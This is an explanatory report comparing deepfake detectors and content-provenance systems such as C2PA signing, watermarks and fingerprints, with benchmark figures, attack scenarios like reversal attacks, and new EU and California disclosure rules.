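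Reality Defender did badly in Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, with an accuracy of 71.3%. It missed few fakes, but it flagged 53.7% of the genuine speech as fake and declined to score 17.2% of the clips, including all those shorter than 1.5 seconds. So many false alarms make a flag weak evidence. If half the clips were fake, about 64% of its flags would be right, compared with 90% in the image example. Buyers therefore can't assume that a company's results in one medium will carry over to another.

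There are reasons for caution about the leaderboard. Podonos ran Reality Defender's system itself, while newer entrants, including Neural Defend, ran their own models and submitted the answers. Resemble AI, which led the first rankings, has also used Podonos's services. The genuine speech comes from three public collections that developers may already have trained on. The review *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) warns that machine learning will exploit flaws in a dataset and produce over-optimistic results. A bank's call centre most needs results for clips that imitate telephone lines. Podonos has made such clips but had published no results for them by the October release.

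Even imperfect audio detectors can improve on human judgement. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 listeners. They recognised fake speech about as well as listeners had in 2021, but accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. A detector that Müller used for comparison stayed above 94.5% in every condition. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells such detectors, and with the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. If the result is right, a good audio detector could help defend genuine recordings as well as catch fakes.

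### The race with new generators

Colman concedes that detection "consistently" lags behind generation, and he proposes constant retraining as the solution. Retraining can help detectors catch up. Shykula and colleagues took their best detector, trained on face manipulations published in 2019, and retrained it on videos from a single newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose from 67% to 97% on videos from Grok Imagine, which were not in its training data, and from 77% to 96% on videos from Veo 3.1.

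Those gains were hard to predict. The same retraining did not improve detection of Kling 3.0. When the team trained on Wan 2.2 instead, the average result barely changed, and training on LTX 2.3 made it worse. Developers can't add one new generator to the training data and assume that the detector will recognise the others.

*A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that a more varied training set raised the detection rate for speech from MiniMax, a commercial generator, from 76% to 92%. The test used only synthetic clips, so it did not measure how often the detector mistakes real speech for fake.

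BitMind has tried to make retraining routine. It draws on an open competition that rewards some participants for producing convincing fakes and others for detecting them, and new generators can enter within hours. BitMind tested successive versions of its detector on media from generators that the oldest version, from November, had not trained on. Between that version and one from April 2026, the AUC rose from 84% to 90% for images and from 86% to 94% for video. BitMind ran this test itself, but the results are direct evidence that frequent updates help.

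The Podonos leaderboard offers less support for detection than it seems to. The leading system's error rate fell from 1.95% in May to 0.07% in October, but Podonos used the same clips throughout, so the improvement doesn't show that the detectors can recognise voices from generators released since.

Young and colleagues at Microsoft are cautiously positive about detectors. They speculate that accuracy could be around 95% when the generator is known and nobody has altered the media to fool the detector. They say off-the-shelf image detectors do much worse, with fewer than 70% of their flags correct on difficult test sets. A fraudster can choose an unfamiliar generator and alter its output, so 95% is closer to a best case than to what an investigator should expect.

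They also argue that the better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and the more harm its remaining mistakes can do. An editor who has seen a detector be right a hundred times may stop calling witnesses, and then confidently publish the next fake it misses. This danger is real, but it applies to any trusted check, including camera signatures, which can be forged. A better detector also makes fewer mistakes, so total harm need not rise. The sensible response is to keep the other checks, which will be difficult if a newsroom bought the detector to save time.

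Deliberate attacks are a harder problem than new generators, because the attacker targets a particular detector. Research that Young and colleagues cite found that sophisticated attacks often cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 70%, and sometimes below 30%. Detectors can improve here too. In Microsoft's experiments, attacks succeeded 41% of the time at first, but only 2% of the time after the team trained the detector on the altered images, a method called adversarial training. Microsoft expects this to stop only less sophisticated attackers, and a determined one can look for a method that the training didn't cover.

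Attackers also learn from a detector's answers, so Microsoft recommends giving access only to trusted partners, limiting how many files they can check and withholding the confidence scores. Reality Defender instead offers a public interface that returns a score. Colman's reason is that trust "shouldn't be a luxury good". Open access does help small newsrooms and lone developers, but it also lets fraudsters test a fake before sending it.

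## Proposals to combine the two

Few advocates of provenance or detection now want to use only one. Microsoft builds both, and Reality Defender advises its customers to adopt C2PA alongside its own detectors. They still disagree about which check should come first and how much of the result the public should see, and neither has fully worked out what to do when the checks conflict.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

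Young and colleagues worked out what a validator could find if a company used a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assume that the company's AI service creates an image in a secure data centre, attaches a signed manifest and embeds a watermark containing an ID number. The company also stores a copy of the manifest, and both the watermark's ID and the image's fingerprint point to that copy. Someone later uploads the image to be checked, perhaps after a platform or an attacker has interfered with it.

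The manifest check has three possible results: the manifest is attached and its hash matches the image, it is attached but its hash doesn't match, or it is missing. The watermark check has five. The validator may find no watermark or fail to complete the search. If it finds one, the watermark may lead to a stored manifest that matches the image, to one that doesn't match, or to nothing. The fingerprint check has the same five. That makes 75 combinations, but some are impossible, and the team lists 60.

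Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence that the file is exactly what the signer signed. They all get there by one of two routes:

- The file has a valid manifest attached, with a hash that matches the file.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, with a hash that matches the file.

If the attached manifest is valid, the validator can stop there. A fingerprint match never gives high confidence, because different images can share a fingerprint. An investigator can still check a possible match by hand.

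The watermark route can help with an image that has lost its manifest, but only if the image is otherwise unchanged, because the hash must still match exactly. If a platform also compressed the image, or someone took a screenshot of it, the hashes would not match, and Young and colleagues class the result as low-confidence.

The analysis also relies heavily on the secure data centre. Young and colleagues think that an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence results unless its maker builds in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that the owner cannot tamper with. Phones are fairly close to meeting this requirement, but personal computers are far from it. The study's best results are therefore for AI images that a cooperative company has labelled, which are probably the least dangerous fakes, while its results for news photographs depend on the security of each device.

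### What the public should see

Microsoft's researchers recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Forensic investigators could also see the weaker signals, since they can weigh them against other evidence. The researchers worry that an ordinary user who sees "AI watermark found" will conclude that the whole image is fake.

A fraudster's AI portrait may reach the victim as a screenshot, with the watermark intact but no matching hash. Under Microsoft's cautious rule, the public tool would not report the watermark, even though surviving such changes is one of the main reasons for having one. It might be better to show the result with modest wording, such as "some or all of this image came from this company's AI tool". Young and colleagues allow for this if the tool clearly separates weak results from strong ones.

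The 60 combinations do not include detectors. Young and colleagues treat them as a last resort for files that the other three methods fail to identify, and as the main defence against malicious use of open or custom-built models. Using detectors last is sensible because checking a signature is exact. But the researchers expect most files to produce no provenance result until C2PA is more common, so a newsroom that followed their advice today would have to use detectors on most of the files it received.

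### Reality Defender's plan

Reality Defender recommends the opposite order. In *Where Provenance Fits in the Detection of Synthetic Media*, Regan, a vice-president at the company, sets out a three-stage plan for businesses worried about fraud. A business first buys and installs Reality Defender's detectors, then requires C2PA signing for the content it creates, and finally uses both together.

His reasoning still holds for an insurer or a bank, which can run a detector on the files it already receives but can't make every customer own a signing camera. Microsoft's order suits a company that controls the AI generator and can mark each image as it is made. Much of the disagreement about order reflects the difference between organisations that produce media and those that receive it.

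Regan is less convincing about how the tools would work together. He writes that every file a business receives goes through the detector, but also that investigators can confirm the origin of properly signed files without one. His suggestion that a flag on an unsigned file gives an insurer "a forensic basis for rejection" of a claim is too strong. Based on his company's results in VendorBench-100, about one flag in ten would be wrong even if half of the files were fake.

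### Letting signed files skip the detector

In the earlier example, a platform had 100 fakes among 100,000 files. Suppose that 40% of the genuine files carry valid credentials and skip the detector, whose recall and specificity are unchanged, and that 10 of the 100 fakes carry forged credentials and skip it too.

| | Every file is scanned | 40% of genuine files skip | 10 forged fakes skip as well |
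|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine files flagged | about 9,490 | about 5,690 | about 5,690 |
| Fakes flagged | about 84 | about 84 | about 75 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Skipping the detector spares about 3,800 honest users a false alarm and gives the platform 40% fewer files to scan. But the flags are still almost always wrong, because the roughly 60,000 genuine files that remain far outnumber the fakes. For half of the flags to be right, more than 99% of genuine files would have to skip the detector.

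Because of the forged credentials, the platform misses about eight fakes that the detector would have caught. Viewers would see those eight with a record suggesting that they came from a camera. If forgers concentrated on the most damaging fakes, such as a false video of a candidate before an election, the count would understate the harm.

If the platform also scanned the signed files, it would catch the eight forgeries but flag about 3,800 genuine signed files, or roughly 450 for each forgery. This is not worthwhile if each flag leads to a label or a removal. It may be worthwhile for the few signed files that are spreading quickly, where a person can check each flag.

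### A genuine photograph that reads as AI

A reversal attack makes genuine media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear genuine, to the tools used to check it. Young and colleagues describe one that requires no forgery. An attacker opens a genuine photograph in an AI editor and makes a trivial change, such as erasing litter from a picture of a violent arrest. The editor correctly records that AI altered the image and adds its watermark. The attacker then circulates this copy, and a simple checking tool reports that the picture is AI-generated or modified. The police can cite that report to dismiss the arrest as fake.

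More detail would help prevent this, but more accurate tools wouldn't, because the report is already accurate. A validator with access to the full manifest can display a thumbnail of the original and outline the part that AI changed, so viewers can see that only some litter was edited. Young and colleagues recommend this kind of display and want platforms to let users download the complete manifest.

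The remedy fails if a platform strips the manifest and compresses the picture, because the watermark may then be the only mark left. This is the best argument for Microsoft's rule about public results, since a tool that followed the rule would not display the misleading watermark. The photographer's own signed original protects her better, if she has one and can get people to look at it. Young and colleagues suggest that a shared network of manifest databases could one day recover the original record, with its earlier date.

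Detectors are open to a similar trick. An attacker can use a generator to make a close synthetic copy of a real photograph, then run the copy through a detector. The detector correctly flags the copy, and the attacker presents the result as evidence that the original is fake. An editor who is shown a detector's verdict should therefore ask which file the detector examined, and preferably run the original through it as well.

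### A signed photograph that a detector flags

A validator may report that a file is an unaltered photograph from a known camera while a detector scores it as fake. The detector may be wrong, or it may be reacting to AI processing that the phone applied automatically. Or someone may have tricked the camera into signing an AI-made image, as researchers have done, or stolen a signing key.

Neither Microsoft's plan nor Regan's has a rule for a file that has valid provenance but is flagged by a detector. In Microsoft's sequence, the validator stops once it finds a valid manifest, so nobody would learn that the detector had flagged the file. Regan describes what to conclude when a file has valid provenance and a clean detector result, or no provenance and a flag, but not in this case.

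When a detector flags a validly signed file, the right response depends on where the file came from. On the platform in the example, such a flag would be right only about once in 450 times, so moderators should normally believe the credential. If half of 100,000 files were fake, as in the fraud example, and the shares of signed genuine files and forged fakes stayed the same, the detector would flag about 1,900 signed genuine files and 4,175 forged fakes. About 69% of these conflicts would involve a fake, so an investigator should hold the payment and look further.

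These figures assume that forgeries are as common as in the invented example and that the detector works equally well on signed files. If credentials are harder to forge than the example assumes, the credential deserves more weight. An investigator can learn more about a particular file by checking whether its certificate has been revoked and how secure the signing device is, and by asking for other frames from the same scene. Averaging the two results into a single "authenticity score" would be a mistake because it would hide the disagreement that gave the investigator a reason to look further.

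Apple avoids part of the problem by running its AI check on the raw sensor data for Reference Image before signing the viewable picture, so it can refuse to sign a suspicious one. This is more useful than warning about a picture that already has a valid credential, although the check could still miss a good forgery.

### What the law means by "detection"

Governments have also combined the two methods, but a rule about "detection" may not involve a deepfake detector. NIST's report AI 100-4 counts reading metadata and watermarks as detection, but it is non-binding guidance. The European Union and California have binding rules, and both mainly use "detection" to mean reading deliberately added marks.

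| Date | Place | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Makers of new AI generators must mark their output and make it detectable |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Makers of large generators must add hidden disclosures and offer a free checking tool |
| 30 September 2026 | California | The duties extend to makers of smaller generators |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking duty extends to generators already on the market |
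| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must look for provenance data, display it and avoid stripping it |
| 2 February 2027 | EU | Companies that signed the EU's code must make their watermark readers work together |
| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras and phones must add disclosures by default |

### The EU's rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI output to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave generators already on the market four extra months to comply, until 2 December 2026.

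The EU AI Act doesn't specify the technology, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) does for companies that choose to sign it. The final version came out on 10 June, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). For most images, audio and video, signatories must use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because the drafters concluded that neither is good enough alone. Fingerprinting is optional.

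The Code's two-layer approach is close to the pairing Microsoft recommends, and it weakens Regan's claim that AI tools which support C2PA satisfy Article 50 through their signed records. Under the Code, a signed record would usually be only one of the two layers. A company may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as two layers.

Signatories must also provide a free tool that reads their marks. The Code defines this kind of detection as finding deliberately added watermarks or verifying deliberately added signed metadata. It uses "forensic detection" for tools that need no earlier marking, such as the detectors Reality Defender sells. Forensic detection is optional, and the drafters judged it not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. Companies that offer it may limit the results to verified experts.

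The Code differs from Microsoft's advice on what the public should see. If the public may encounter a company's AI images, people must be able to check them for each kind of mark, including the watermark. The checking tool must also show, where technically feasible, whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic detection. This should help a careful user, but it won't stop the reversal attack with the erased litter. Showing which part of a picture AI changed would help much more, but the Code leaves that optional.

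A person who finds a suspicious picture may currently have to try one company's watermark reader after another. By February 2027, signatories must adopt a way to avoid this, such as a shared service or a public marker in the file that indicates which reader to use.

### California's rules

California's AI Transparency Act originally required large AI companies to offer an "AI detection tool". The name was misleading because the tool only had to assess whether the company's own system had made or altered a file and report any provenance data it found. An amendment, SB 1000, renamed it a "disclosure verification tool". Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that the change took effect immediately on 30 September and the Act now covers AI generators of any size that are publicly accessible in the state.

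SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. The bill's author worried that visible labels would make people assume unlabelled content was authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). Companies must still embed a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", to the extent technically feasible. That qualification matters because sophisticated attackers can remove even the best current watermarks, according to Young and colleagues.

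The amendment exempts minor changes, such as cropping, resizing and adjusting colour, so some harmless edits would not cause a photograph to be labelled as AI-altered. However, the text published by CalMatters (2026) doesn't list erasing an object as exempt, so the attacker who removed the litter would still obtain an AI disclosure. The disclosure must convey "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content". If companies take this to mean they must say which, viewers could at least distinguish an edited photograph from a wholly synthetic one.

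The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) bars sites that offer AI models for download from knowingly providing ones that lack the required disclosures, starting in January 2027. This may reduce the supply of models that add no marks, but it won't affect copies that people have already downloaded or stop someone from disabling the marking on their own computer. Investigators will still need detectors for fakes made in these ways.

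The same law also imposes duties on large platforms, starting in January. They must "detect" whether a file contains provenance data in a widely adopted format, but they don't have to classify files that contain none. They must show users whether a generator or a camera made the content, and must not knowingly strip the data if they can technically avoid it. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) noted in August that legislators were considering a bill, AB 2713, that would rework these duties.

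If platforms comply, this duty could do much to fix the missing labels and stripped credentials that auditors found in 2025 and 2026. But Young and colleagues warn that it may also cover unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. An attacker could change the date on a real photograph of an old disaster, and a platform might then display the false date as provenance. SB 1000's new definition of provenance data still doesn't require a signature. Requiring one would close this gap but would also exclude the unsigned field in which Meta records its AI labels, unless Meta switched to signed records.
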